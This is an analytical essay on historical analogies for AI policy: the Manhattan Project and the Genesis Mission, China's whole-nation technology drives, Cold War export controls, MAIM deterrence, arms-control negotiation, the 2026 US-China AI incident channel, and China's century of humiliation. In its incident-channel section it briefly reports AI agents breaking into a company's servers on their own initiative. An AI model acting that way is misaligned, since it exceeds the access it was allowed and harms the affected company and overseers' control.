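Trump's executive order of 24 November 2025, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), is the nearest thing to an official AI Manhattan Project. It calls for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". Administration officials also compared the two in scale, as McKenzie (2025) reported in *Trump Administration Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Boost Science through AI*. The comparison suits the Department of Energy, which leads the mission, because the department and its national laboratories grew out of the wartime project.

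The Genesis Mission is meant to use AI in science, and the Department of Energy is to build a shared platform for it from supercomputers, federal datasets, scientific AI models and robotic laboratories. The department had 60 days to list at least 20 problems to work on, in fields that included biotechnology, nuclear fusion, critical materials and semiconductors, and 270 days to show the platform working on one of them. *Energy Department Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025) gives the aim as doubling the productivity and impact of American research. This would be valuable, but no single event could show that the mission had succeeded, as the Trinity test in New Mexico in July 1945 did for the Manhattan Project.

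Trump specified no amount of funding in the order, and six clauses make the work depend on congressional appropriations. In December 2025 the department announced a first round of just over $320 million. At its peak, the Manhattan Project took a share of GDP that would be worth about 300 times as much today. The mission also uses computers and staff that the department already pays for, so its full cost is higher than $320 million but still far below the Manhattan Project's.

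The mission is not very secret either. Some of the data is classified, and the order requires vetting and cybersecurity for outside partners. But the order also provides for student fellowships and for rules on who can commercialise the results, and the energy secretary must count publications as a sign of progress. The White House describes the mission as uniting 15 federal agencies with industry, universities and the national laboratories.

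| | Goal | Money | Secrecy | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Manhattan Project** | An atomic bomb | About $2 billion, peaking near 0.4% of GDP | Hidden from most of Congress and its own workers | The Army, universities and contractors |
| **Aschenbrenner's Project** | Superintelligence | Trillions of dollars | A secure site, though Congress would know | Merged private labs under government direction |
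| **Commission's 2024 proposal** | AGI | Multi-year contracts, with no sum named | Left open | Private companies |
| **Genesis Mission** | Progress on 20 or more scientific problems | No sum in the order; a first round of about $320 million | Security rules on a shared platform | National laboratories with outside partners |

Genesis therefore has little in common with the Manhattan Project beyond its sponsor and rhetoric. In October 2026 Trump also announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Despite the name, it is a task force to coordinate the government's work on AI.

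### Two Bombs, One Satellite

China's best-known crash programme began in January 1955, when Mao Zedong and other leaders decided to build an atomic bomb. The "two bombs" in its name are the nuclear bomb and the guided missile, because the Chinese word *dan* can mean either. China tested an atomic bomb in October 1964, fired a missile with a live nuclear warhead in 1966, and exploded a hydrogen bomb in June 1967. It launched the satellite in April 1970.

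The Soviet Union helped at first with training, equipment and sample missiles. In June 1959 it went back on a promise to supply a prototype bomb, and the next year it withdrew its experts. Chinese engineers gave their bomb project the code name 596, after the year and month of the Soviet refusal. China was then suffering a famine that killed tens of millions of people, and in 1961 its leaders argued over whether to continue the project. Chen Yi, the foreign minister, is supposed to have said that China must have the bomb even if the Chinese had to pawn their trousers.

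From late 1962 a special committee under Premier Zhou Enlai could order ministries, factories and army units to give the programme whatever it needed. Officials still cite this as proof that a socialist state can "concentrate resources to accomplish large undertakings". In 1999 the Party gave medals to 23 of the scientists, who now appear in school lessons as models of patriotic self-sacrifice.

Americans remember the Manhattan Project as a story about being first. China was the fifth country to test a nuclear weapon and the fifth to launch a satellite on its own rocket, and its leaders draw a lesson about self-reliance, that China can make a technology even if foreigners refuse to sell it. Starting later made the task easier in one respect, because by 1955 everyone knew that a bomb was possible and roughly how one worked. In Levin and Maas's terms, the Chinese programme started on the runway.

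The usual retelling plays down the foreign contribution. The programme began with Soviet help, and several of its leading scientists had trained in the West. Qian Xuesen, who led the missile work, had helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. The American government came to suspect him of communism, and in 1955 it let him leave for China.

### The new-type whole-nation system

Chinese officials call the general method the "whole-nation system" (*juguo tizhi*), a phrase many people first met in connection with state training for Olympic athletes. The "new-type" version is supposed to work in a market economy. The state picks the technologies and organises the effort, while companies do much of the research and are expected to sell the results.

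Xi Jinping applied the example of Two Bombs, One Satellite to chips in April 2018. Ten days earlier, Washington had barred American firms from supplying ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company that could not function without American components. On a visit to Wuhan that included a chip factory, Xi recalled that China had tightened its belt and completed the programme under a foreign blockade, and said it should again give up its illusions and rely on itself. The analogy was largely apt because in both cases a foreign power had cut off something China needed and could not yet make.

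In September 2022, a month before the American export controls began, a Party commission that Xi chairs adopted guidelines for using the new-type system on "key core technologies". In April 2025 Xi told a Politburo study session on AI to make full use of the system and to concentrate on high-end chips and basic software. The Party's proposals for the 2026–2030 five-year plan call for "extraordinary measures" in integrated circuits and several other fields. The proposals discuss AI mostly under a different heading, as something to spread through the economy.

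The closest counterpart to Los Alamos may be a laboratory in Shenzhen. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team there, which included former engineers of the Dutch company ASML, had built a prototype of the machine that prints the most advanced chips. Only ASML sells such machines, and export controls keep them out of China. According to Reuters, some recruits worked under false names, Huawei coordinated companies and institutes across the country, and people involved called the effort China's Manhattan Project. The prototype had not yet made a working chip. The project had most of the features that Genesis lacks, including a single goal and strict secrecy.

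Chinese critics have objected to the method since before the export controls. In the spring of 2018 Wu Jinglian, one of the country's best-known economists, warned that it was dangerous to talk of developing chips through the whole-nation system at any cost. Wu has long argued that officials who direct industry waste money and crowd out the competition that produces innovation. Chips also differ from nuclear bombs, whose only customer is the state, which needs them to work and cares little about the price. A chip has to be cheap and reliable enough for people to choose it over a rival's, and a programme that ignores cost gets no warning when its chips are uncompetitive. The government began developing the Y-10 airliner in 1970 with much the same methods. The plane flew in 1980 but never found a market, and the government gave it up a few years later.

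The chip drive has produced some expensive failures. Hongxin, a company in Wuhan, promised a factory worth more than 100 billion yuan and collapsed without making chips for sale. In 2022 investigators detained several executives connected with the main state chip fund on suspicion of corruption. The government still started a third round of the fund in 2024, with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). Defenders of the drive can point to the advanced processor that Huawei put in a phone in 2023 despite US export controls.

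The whole-nation system deserves much less credit for China's AI models. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, and Moonshot AI is a start-up with private investors. Lin (2026), in *Forged in a Knife Fight*, observes that China's plan to lead in AI by 2030 comes up in practically every congressional briefing on the subject, and points to the brutal competition among Chinese companies. Yu (2026), in *China's Approach to AI*, uses the terms "infrastructural statecraft" and "managed pluralism", which fit a government that helps supply the foundations and lets many firms compete within political limits. American officials who cite Beijing's plan as evidence of a Chinese Manhattan Project for AGI are looking at the wrong part of the industry.

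### Who has the talent and the chips

The most serious practical objection to an American crash programme is that private firms already have the researchers and computing power the state would need to concentrate. In 1942 there was no commercial market for enriched uranium, and physicists who wanted to study a chain reaction at full scale had to work for the government. Today the leading researchers work for AI companies, which pay far more than a government laboratory could. These companies also own or rent the computing power, and earn money from it by selling AI to the public.

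A government that merged the AI labs would have to decide what to do about their customers and foreign staff, some of whom would leave. Groves had the money to run several enrichment methods at once. A merger would also lose the benefit of competition, which now leads rival labs to explore different methods without anyone having to plan it.

Aschenbrenner replies that the Project need not look like nationalisation. He compares it to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. He points out that Boeing developed the B-29 bomber, a more expensive wartime project than the atomic bomb, and later used what it learned from military aircraft to build airliners. DuPont's part at Hanford supports him, because the wartime state also lacked the engineers it needed and got them by contract.

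This answers the objection about talent but somewhat weakens the analogy. Boeing and Lockheed Martin build bombers and fighters to the government's order, whereas the AI companies would have large commercial businesses and would sell the government a version of what they sell to everyone else. Aschenbrenner concedes that his scheme would be "unprecedentedly privatized" for anything in the same class as weapons of mass destruction. Above all, he wants the state to provide security and a chain of command, and Congress could legislate for both without merging the laboratories or appropriating a trillion dollars.

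The same reasoning helps to explain why the Chinese state's most secretive programme has been in chipmaking equipment. Chinese companies could not buy the machines and had no prospect of developing them profitably on their own, which left a gap for the state to fill. There is no such gap for the American government to fill in AI models. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (August 2026) considered a more modest form of involvement, in which the government would own part of the companies. It dealt mainly with how to share the wealth that AI might create. A shareholding would give the government a claim on a laboratory's profits, but would not by itself give it any say over the laboratory's secrets or its next model.

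## The Cold War as a guide to rivalry and arms control

The Cold War lasted more than forty years, and the two superpowers tried policies ranging from trade embargoes and threats of annihilation to arms treaties. People who use it as a guide to AI can therefore draw opposite lessons, depending on which years they have in mind. Some want the United States to outcompete China and deny it technology, some want each country to deter the other from rushing to build superintelligence, and some want the two governments to negotiate. They agree on most of the historical facts but disagree on every one of Khong's six tasks.

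| Task | Outcompete and deny | Deter | Negotiate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define the situation | A long contest with a hostile system | Two powers able to wreck each other's AI projects | Two rivals exposed to the same accidents |
| Assess the stakes | Which system leads the world | Survival, if one side gets superintelligence alone | Survival, if a machine or an official makes a mistake |
| Suggest a policy | Export controls and more spending | Credible threats of sabotage | Hotlines, inspections and treaties |
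| Predict success | The Soviet Union fell behind and collapsed | The superpowers never fought a nuclear war | Moscow and Washington reached agreements despite their hostility |
| Judge the morality | Free countries should not equip a dictatorship | No state may gamble with everyone's survival | Rivals owe each other a warning |
| Warn of dangers | Trade that strengthens the rival | A secret bid for dominance | A crisis in which nobody can get through |

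### Outcompete and deny

Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, and Mike Gallagher, who chaired the House committee on China, argued in Foreign Affairs in 2024 that the United States should try to win its contest with Beijing rather than manage it. They took Ronald Reagan as their model and wanted to cut China's access to Western technology.

During the Cold War, Western governments restricted exports to communist countries through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. It began work in Paris in January 1950 and eventually had 17 members. It kept common lists of weapons, nuclear equipment and civilian goods with military uses, and any member could veto an exception. China has faced such controls before. From 1952 to 1957, the members applied a stricter list to China than to the Soviet Union.

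The best evidence for denying technology to a rival comes from computers. In the late 1960s Soviet planners chose to copy IBM's System/360 instead of developing their own designs, and their engineers then spent years reproducing machines that IBM was already replacing. When a technology improves that fast, a country that gets each generation late stays behind even if it copies perfectly. In September 2022, three weeks before the United States restricted sales of AI chips to China, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, dropped the older aim of staying a couple of generations ahead. He said the United States needed "as large of a lead as possible".

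Today's export controls can also target a narrower chokepoint, ASML's machines, whereas Soviet buyers could shop for machine tools in several countries. In the early 1980s, a Toshiba subsidiary in Japan and a Norwegian state company secretly sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines that could shape quieter submarine propellers.

It is hard to know how much CoCom achieved. The Soviet Union had a planned economy that struggled to mass-produce reliable electronics even from stolen designs, so its computers might have lagged even without the embargo. China has competitive private companies and a market that American chipmakers badly want to sell to. If central planning was the main reason Soviet computers lagged, export controls will hold China back much less. So far Chinese AI developers are months behind the Americans, compared with years for Soviet computer makers.

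CoCom also dealt with goods that had to cross a border, whereas a Chinese company can use an American chip in a third country by logging in to it remotely. Washington tightened its rules on such access in November 2026. Experts cited in *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics* (Castillo and Kurtenbach, 2026) said the change closed a loophole that had given access to billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia's best chips.

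### Deter

By the late 1960s each superpower had enough protected missiles to absorb a nuclear attack and still destroy the attacker. Strategists called this mutual assured destruction, or MAD. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then the head of the data company Scale AI. They argued that AI has its own version, "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM. Their reasoning goes roughly as follows:

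1. A state that alone controlled superintelligence could dominate or disarm all the others.
2. A state that built superintelligence and lost control of it would endanger everyone, including its rivals.
3. A rival therefore loses whether the project succeeds or fails, and has a strong reason to stop it early.
4. The rival has the means to stop it. Its spies could corrupt a training run, its hackers could attack the data centre or the power supply, and as a last resort it could bomb the site.
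5. Each state expects this and decides not to make the attempt.

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that states can already do what the fourth step requires, so MAIM is already in effect and needs no treaty. It recommends that governments make MAIM more stable by announcing how they would escalate and by building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill few people.

Hendrycks and his co-authors oppose a Manhattan Project for AI for the same reason. Groves's secrecy would be hard to repeat, because satellites would easily spot a desert site with enough chips and power plants for superintelligence. The Chinese government would have to assume that the Americans wanted permanent supremacy, and it could respond with theft or sabotage. If this argument is right, Aschenbrenner's secure site would be a target for China.

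Critics have focused on whether a rival could tell when to act. A missile launch is a definite event that satellites can detect. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, has objected that governments have no comparably clear view of a rival's progress in AI, and no agreed red line. A dangerous training run might take place in the same building as an ordinary commercial one, and a better algorithm needs no new building. In the late 1950s American politicians badly overestimated the number of Soviet missiles, even though missiles are easier to count than AI progress is to measure.

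A simple inequality shows why the uncertainty matters. A state gains by sabotaging a rival's project if

*pL > C*

where *p* is the chance that the project will soon produce superintelligence, *L* is the loss the state would then suffer, and *C* is the cost of the sabotage, including retaliation. If a government thinks *L* is a thousand times *C*, it has reason to attack any project with more than a one-in-a-thousand chance of success. The enormous stakes make the threat of sabotage believable, but they also give governments a reason to attack projects that are almost certainly harmless.

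Hendrycks has proposed a threshold: the point at which AI systems do AI research with almost no human help. This would be easier to define than superintelligence, but a foreign government would still have to find out how much of a company's research AI was doing, and companies hand over research to AI gradually.

MAIM also differs from MAD in that a state may well gain by acting first, sabotaging a rival's data centres before its own come under attack. Under MAD neither side could gain by striking first, because the other could still retaliate. Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor is in this respect a closer precedent than the superpower stand-off, but not a very encouraging one, since Iraq responded by greatly expanding a secret weapons programme.

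### Negotiate

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented the United Nations with an American offer to give up the atomic bomb. An international authority would control every dangerous stage of nuclear work, from the uranium mine onwards, and the Americans would dispose of their bombs once the system was working. The plan drew on an earlier State Department report, to which Baruch had added a rule that no country could veto the punishment of a violator. Soviet diplomats replied that the Americans should destroy their weapons first. Less than three weeks after Baruch's speech, the US Navy tested an atomic bomb at Bikini Atoll. The plan was effectively dead by the end of the year.

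Scholars disagree about why the Baruch Plan failed, and Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, collects several of their explanations in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*. Boudreaux and colleagues think the Soviets saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, and conclude that a country will not accept an AI agreement that locks in its rival's lead. If the United States proposed freezing AI development while keeping its export controls in force, Beijing would suspect the same motive. Zaidi and Dafoe also blame secrecy, worries about sovereignty and American domestic politics. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a Soviet bomb in August 1945, so he might have refused a fairer offer too.

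Advocates of negotiation can find better examples after 1962. During the Cuban missile crisis, Washington took almost twelve hours to receive and decode one of Khrushchev's letters. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to install a direct line, which opened on 30 August. The "red telephone" was a pair of teleprinters, because officials thought leaders were less likely to misunderstand a written message. It proved useful in June 1967, when Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty, during the Six-Day War. President Johnson sent American aircraft towards the ship and used the line to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, why they were flying there.

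The United States and the Soviet Union signed a partial test ban in 1963, a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1968 and limits on their own missiles in 1972. In 1987 they agreed to destroy a whole class of missiles under inspection. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the 1968 treaty became possible only once both superpowers were vulnerable to nuclear attack and wanted to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons. They doubt that AI negotiators will get far until the major powers agree on what a stable balance in AI would be.

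Baker, another of the scholars in Hatz's review, thinks inspectors could check compliance with AI agreements about as well as with nuclear ones if they concentrated on chips. However, chips are harder to detect than uranium because they give off no radiation, and counting them would do nothing about model weights that someone had already released.

Governments can also help a rival avoid accidents without limiting what either side builds. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, studied how the United States decided whether to share nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. One such technology is the permissive action link, a lock that stops anyone without the code from arming a weapon. The basic idea is so simple that John McNaughton, a Pentagon official, could pass it on to the Soviets in a public speech in 1962. Ding finds that more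 complex safety technology requires close technical cooperation and considerable trust, because each side risks exposing sensitive information. American laboratories cooperated in this way with Russia after the Soviet collapse. A similar exchange with Chinese weapons laboratories ended in the late 1990s amid American accusations of spying.

If Ding is right, American and Chinese officials could fairly easily compare lists of the dangerous abilities they test AI models for. Helping each other protect model weights would be much harder, because each side would have to reveal how it protects its own.

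### The 2026 dialogue and incident channel

Trump and Xi agreed to set up an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents when they met in Washington in September 2026. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that some people likened the channel to the red telephone. The White House said both sides would now refer to AI as "super intelligence", though Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) still called it AI.

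The two countries may have come close to such an incident a few months earlier. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the agreement, relays a CNN report about an American special operations analyst who used an AI chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship. The chatbot wrongly reported that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons components to Iran. American forces were already preparing to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment, and neither government has publicly linked the episode to the new channel. A hotline would have helped only if the Americans had believed a Chinese denial. Careful checking by one's own side protects better against this sort of mistake.

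The channel still lacks most of what would make it work:

- **A definition.** The White House did not say what would count as an incident, as Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, points out. Huxiu's commentator adds that the two sides have not settled who decides whether a threat is serious.
- **Rules.** Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, calls for agreement on how fast to report, what information to share and what should happen to a side that keeps quiet.
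- **Staff.** For now the channel amounts to an open line between Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, according to Yang (2026), in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*. In mid-November EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still did not say who would run it or what would follow an alert.

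The superpowers filled the first of these gaps with an agreement in September 1971, eight years after the hotline opened. Each promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. A similar agreement on AI would be harder to negotiate because no AI incident is as unmistakable as a detonation. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Chinese officials would probably want to hear about an American AI system that attacked a company on its own initiative, but American officials might well think the incident did not concern China.

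Yang objects to using the hotline as a template for AI. A handful of states own the world's nuclear weapons, keep them in known places and control them through chains of command, whereas AI models spread to developers everywhere. Yang would rather treat AI risk like a pathogen, with an early-warning system. This is a good argument for doing more than opening a hotline, but a hotline can still help when two governments misread each other over AI.

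A bigger worry is that Beijing might not answer a hotline in a crisis. When an American spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter in 2001, American diplomats could not get Chinese officials on the phone. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the Pentagon. Moscow and Washington, by contrast, had regular contact on arms control within a few years of opening their hotline. *Before the first AI crisis*, a blog post by Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), recommends such contact for Washington and Beijing, which "need a habit of talking".

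The next attempt came in Shenzhen, at the November summit of Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a group of 21 Pacific Rim economies. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent had said beforehand that the dialogue would let the two countries share methods of testing models. On 19 November Xi told the other leaders that they were passengers in the same boat and should cooperate on technology. Trump promised to oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate AI. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the two men had a warm, hour-long meeting but that their disputes over AI chips remained.

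The Trump administration thus accepts the Cold War precedent of a hotline but not that of treaties. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had said in September that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". The administration also tightened its chip restrictions in the same week as the summit. Such restrictions are compatible with dialogue, since CoCom kept working throughout the arms control talks of the 1970s. But in *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that competition makes it very difficult for the two countries to take aggressive action together, even though both want to avoid a catastrophe.

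### Chinese lessons from the Cold War

Chinese officials more often use the Cold War as an accusation. They use "Cold War mentality" to mean the habit of dividing the world into blocs and treating another country's gain as one's own loss. The Chinese embassy in Washington used the phrase in 2022 against an American bill to subsidise chip factories. Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 makes the same complaint about AI and opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to hold back other countries. In July 2025 Li Qiang, China's premier, warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. The charge suits a government that resents export controls, but it also contains a real historical claim, that the Cold War was a damaging and avoidable mistake by both sides.

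Yan Xuetong, a political scientist at Tsinghua University, argued in 2020 that the rivalry between the United States and China in digital technology would differ from the Cold War because they would compete mainly for technological advantage, without trying to spread an ideology. He expected an uneasy peace between them.

A different Chinese reading focuses on the Soviet collapse. David Shambaugh, an American scholar who surveyed Chinese writing on the subject, found the arms race among many proposed causes. In the 1980s the CIA estimated that the Soviet military took around 15 percent of the country's output, more than twice the American share. Someone who applies this lesson to AI would advise China not to try to match American spending on chips.

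Li Song, China's ambassador for disarmament, came close to this position in December 2021, when he presented a Chinese paper on military AI to a UN meeting. The paper urged countries not to seek absolute military advantage through AI. It did not mention the Soviet Union, and China had other reasons to ask a stronger rival for restraint.

It is unclear how much the exhaustion argument influences Xi. In a speech to Party officials in December 2012, he blamed the Soviet collapse on lost ideological conviction and the Party's loss of control over the army. The argument also has less historical support than it appears to. Moscow never built an equivalent of Reagan's "Star Wars" missile defence, and the planned economy was failing for reasons that went well beyond military spending. American companies now spend the most on AI, so one could as easily argue that the United States is the country at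 risk of exhausting itself.

### Can an analogy help without close similarity?

Hatz reviewed 43 studies that use nuclear history to advise on AI. The studies cover early attempts to control the bomb, international security, treaties and institutions, and domestic safety rules. Critics of such comparisons object that AI is software and that private companies lead its development. Hatz replies that these differences are a problem mainly for people who want to copy a nuclear policy directly. Researchers also use nuclear history to borrow concepts, learn from failures and take bold proposals more seriously, and she argues that none of these uses requires nuclear weapons and AI to be closely similar.

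MAIM is one of her examples of a borrowed concept. Anyone who compares it carefully with MAD has to ask what would count as an attack and who could survive one, which are useful questions about AI. But the name also suggests a stable balance, and MAIM lacks what made MAD stable, so the concept is likely to mislead people who remember only the name.

Her argument is less convincing for lessons from failure. Some people predict that an AI agreement favouring the United States will fail because the Baruch Plan did, but this reasoning requires the same cause to be at work in both cases. If Stalin would have refused any plan, the Baruch Plan's failure is not evidence that unfair terms make agreements fail. Without structural similarity, one failure shows at most that such plans sometimes fail.

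Hatz also counts it as a lesson when scholars find that a nuclear policy would not suit AI. Many have concluded this about an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. But they reached that conclusion largely by studying how software differs from uranium, and the nuclear case mainly gave them a policy to evaluate.

Her argument is strongest when she discusses bold proposals. In 1946 American officials seriously proposed giving an international body a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work. Even if AI has little in common with uranium, this is good evidence that governments can consider such an idea, though it gives no reason to think the idea would work.

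The review cannot show how often the comparison improves policy. Hatz included only studies that drew on nuclear history and made recommendations about AI, so most were presumably written by people who already found the comparison worthwhile. She also searched only for work in English, which leaves out most of what Chinese scholars have written. The incident channel provides a small test of her argument. Negotiators who knew the 1971 agreement would ask for a list of reportable events. They would be right to do so, even though an AI system escaping control differs greatly from an accidental missile launch, because in both cases neither government can count on a warning unless both know when to give one.

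## The century of humiliation and the fear of falling behind

Chinese leaders say that foreign powers were able to invade their country in the nineteenth century because it had missed the industrial revolutions. They expect AI to bring another one and conclude that China must not miss it. They usually also draw the lesson that China must make its most important technologies itself, because a foreign supplier can always stop selling.

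The comparison performs all six of Khong's tasks. It defines the situation as a technological revolution that will decide which countries are strong, and the stake as China's independence. The policy is to catch up and own the core technologies, and officials expect it to succeed because it worked for the Two Bombs, One Satellite program. They regard foreign restrictions as a continuation of an old injustice, and they warn that a China that falls behind will be bullied again.

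### The defeats and their lesson

The First Opium War began after a Chinese official, Lin Zexu, destroyed more than 20,000 chests of opium that British merchants had smuggled into Guangzhou. China lost, and in 1842 it gave up Hong Kong island and opened five ports to British trade. British and French troops burned the emperor's Summer Palace in 1860. Japan destroyed China's northern fleet and took Taiwan in the war of 1894–95, and in 1900 the soldiers of eight foreign powers occupied Beijing. Japan invaded again in the 1930s, and millions of Chinese died before it surrendered in 1945.

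Xi Jinping gave his fullest account of these defeats in June 2014, 120 years after the first war with Japan, in a speech to China's academies of science and engineering. He said that after the Ming dynasty China's rulers closed the country and grew conceited, and so missed repeated chances to make it rich and strong. After the Opium War, he said, China kept losing to countries with far smaller economies, populations and territories. He concluded that size does not make a country strong, and that backward science and technology was "one of the roots" of China's falling behind and being beaten.

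Those last words allude to a saying familiar to Chinese schoolchildren, *luohou jiu yao aida*, or "those who fall behind get beaten". It comes from a speech Stalin gave to industrial managers in February 1931. He said old Russia had been beaten continually because of its backwardness, and he listed the victors, from the Mongol khans to the Japanese barons. He said the Soviet Union was fifty or a hundred years behind and had to catch up in ten. Germany invaded ten years later, which made the speech look prophetic.

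Mao Zedong adapted the line in 1956, according to the magazine Asterisk. In 1963 he said that nearly every imperialist power had been able to attack China because its social system was rotten and its economy and technology were backward. The Party holds that the 1949 revolution dealt with the first problem, which leaves technology as the remaining concern. Deng Xiaoping told a national science conference in 1978 that China had fallen behind, as FactorDaily's *Science and state power in China* recounts, and made science one of the four areas to modernise.

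In May 2016 Xi warned that a country too slow to innovate could "miss an entire era", in the official English version of his speech *Build China into a World Leader in Science and Technology*. In January 2026 he told ministers and provincial leaders that AI was an "epoch-making technological transformation" and likened it to the industrial revolution, according to Tom's Hardware's *Xi Jinping calls AI epoch-making*. Officials usually speak of a "new round" of technological revolution and industrial transformation. The Center for Strategic Translation's *New Round of Techno-Scientific Revolution and Industrial Transformation* explains that Party leaders mean a change that could reorder the world, as steam power did in the nineteenth century.

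### Was technology the cause?

The argument depends on a general rule that countries behind in technology get invaded, and some of China's own defeats support that rule better than others. The First Opium War supports it well, because Britain had an iron steamship, the *Nemesis*, that could tow warships up Chinese rivers and destroy wooden junks with little difficulty.

The war of 1894–95 fits much less well. China had bought two German-built battleships that were heavier than anything in the Japanese fleet. The historian Benjamin Elman, in *China and the World History of Science*, reports that many observers before the war thought the Chinese forces superior, if only in numbers. After the war, writers in both countries recast three decades of Chinese industrial reform as a technological catastrophe. In *Naval Warfare and the Refraction of China's Self-Strengthening Reforms*, Elman writes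 that Chinese scholars now attribute the defeat to poor weapons, but also to bad training, weak leadership, vested interests, lack of money and low morale.

Some Chinese accounts reverse the causation and blame fighting for the country's scientific backwardness. Song Jian, a missile scientist who once ran the government's science commission, said in Hong Kong in 2009 that China had been too busy fighting for a hundred years to do any science. He read out a list of 21 upheavals between 1840 and 1949. Only seven were conflicts with foreign powers, and nearly all the rest were rebellions, coups and civil wars. On this account, internal disorder kept China backward, and better laboratories would have made little difference.

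So technology was one cause among several, which is consistent with Xi's phrase "one of the roots." The saying omits that qualification, and anyone who reasons from the saying alone will overestimate what better AI can do for a country's security.

Xi's diagnosis also contains two lessons that can conflict. If China fell behind because its rulers shut out the world, it should stay open to foreign science, and Xi told the academicians that independent innovation did not mean working behind closed doors. But he also told them that China must not become a "technological vassal" of other countries. An official deciding whether Chinese companies may buy a better American chip could cite the same speech for either answer.

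### A hand on the throat

The Chinese term for a technology that a foreign country can withhold is *ka bozi*, "gripping the neck", often translated as "stranglehold" or "chokepoint". Xi used it long before the American chip controls. In September 2013, he told a Politburo study session to put great effort into "stranglehold" areas, according to Liu Li, a Tsinghua University professor who has collected Xi's remarks on catching up. In fields where China could not catch up even by 2050, Xi wanted "asymmetric" measures, meaning ways to compete without matching the leaders at everything.

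The fear therefore predates the export controls of October 2022 by nine years. The controls seemed to confirm it, as had Washington's decision to cut off the telecoms company ZTE in April 2018. After that decision, the official newspaper *Science and Technology Daily* ran a series on 35 technologies that foreigners could use to strangle China, including chips and the machines that print them. On 28 May Xi told the academies that China could not get key technologies by asking, buying or begging. The Party's journal *Qiushi* published the text only in March 2021, and *Strive to Become the World's Primary Center for Science* is an English translation. In October 2018 Xi applied the same idea to AI, telling the Politburo to keep core AI technologies firmly in China's own hands.

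Xi described the new restrictions in March 2023 as part of an "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression" of China by US-led Western countries. American officials say the controls are narrow and protect national security, but many Chinese writers think their purpose is to keep China down. Huang Ping, a scholar in Shenzhen, argues in a 2025 essay translated in Sinification's *China's AI Path and the Needham Question* that Washington wants to turn AI into a new kind of "colonial" tool by controlling the chips, models and interfaces on which other countries depend.

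DeepSeek's success was satisfying for the same reason. The Ideas Letter's *Shooting the Suns* quotes a popular Chinese post that called DeepSeek's model a "demon-revealing mirror", with American monopoly as the demon. In folklore, these mirrors show a disguised spirit's true form.

### How schools teach the story

In *Never Forget National Humiliation* (2012), the political scientist Zheng Wang shows that textbooks under Mao taught modern Chinese history as a story of victory rather than humiliation, in which the Party led workers and peasants against their class enemies. After the army ended the 1989 protests by killing large numbers of civilians in Beijing, Deng said that the Party's biggest mistake of the decade had been in education. Few young people still believed in communism, so the leadership turned to patriotism instead.

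The campaign ran from kindergarten to university. New textbooks gave much more space to what foreigners had done to China. The government designated museums, battlefields and memorials as "patriotic education bases" and sent schools to visit them. By Wang's count, 40 of the first 100 national sites commemorate conflicts with foreign countries. Mentions of the century of humiliation in the *People's Daily*, the Party newspaper, rose from the early 1990s. A law on patriotic education took effect in January 2024.

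According to Asterisk, every pupil now learns that the late Qing government closed the country off, missed the industrial revolution and suffered for it. Wang thinks the campaign worked because the events were real and families remembered them. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, was born in 1985 and went through school as the new curriculum came in, as did most of the engineers he has hired.

### The Needham question

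Joseph Needham, a Cambridge biochemist who became a historian of China, asked why modern science arose in Europe rather than in China, which had for centuries been better at putting knowledge of nature to practical use. Chinese scholars have argued over the answer for decades. The question has become relevant to AI because each proposed answer identifies a weakness China might still have.

Xi told the academicians in 2014 that he had long wondered why China fell behind. He gave the example of the Kangxi emperor, who studied with Jesuit missionaries in the late seventeenth century, once for two years and five months without a break. In 1708 the court commissioned the missionaries to map the empire, and ten years later it had one of the best maps in the world. Officials then locked the map away in the palace. The missionaries took their data home and published it, so for a long time Europeans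 knew China's geography better than the Chinese did. Xi concluded that knowledge is useless until a society applies it, and he used the story to argue for reforming the links between laboratories and industry.

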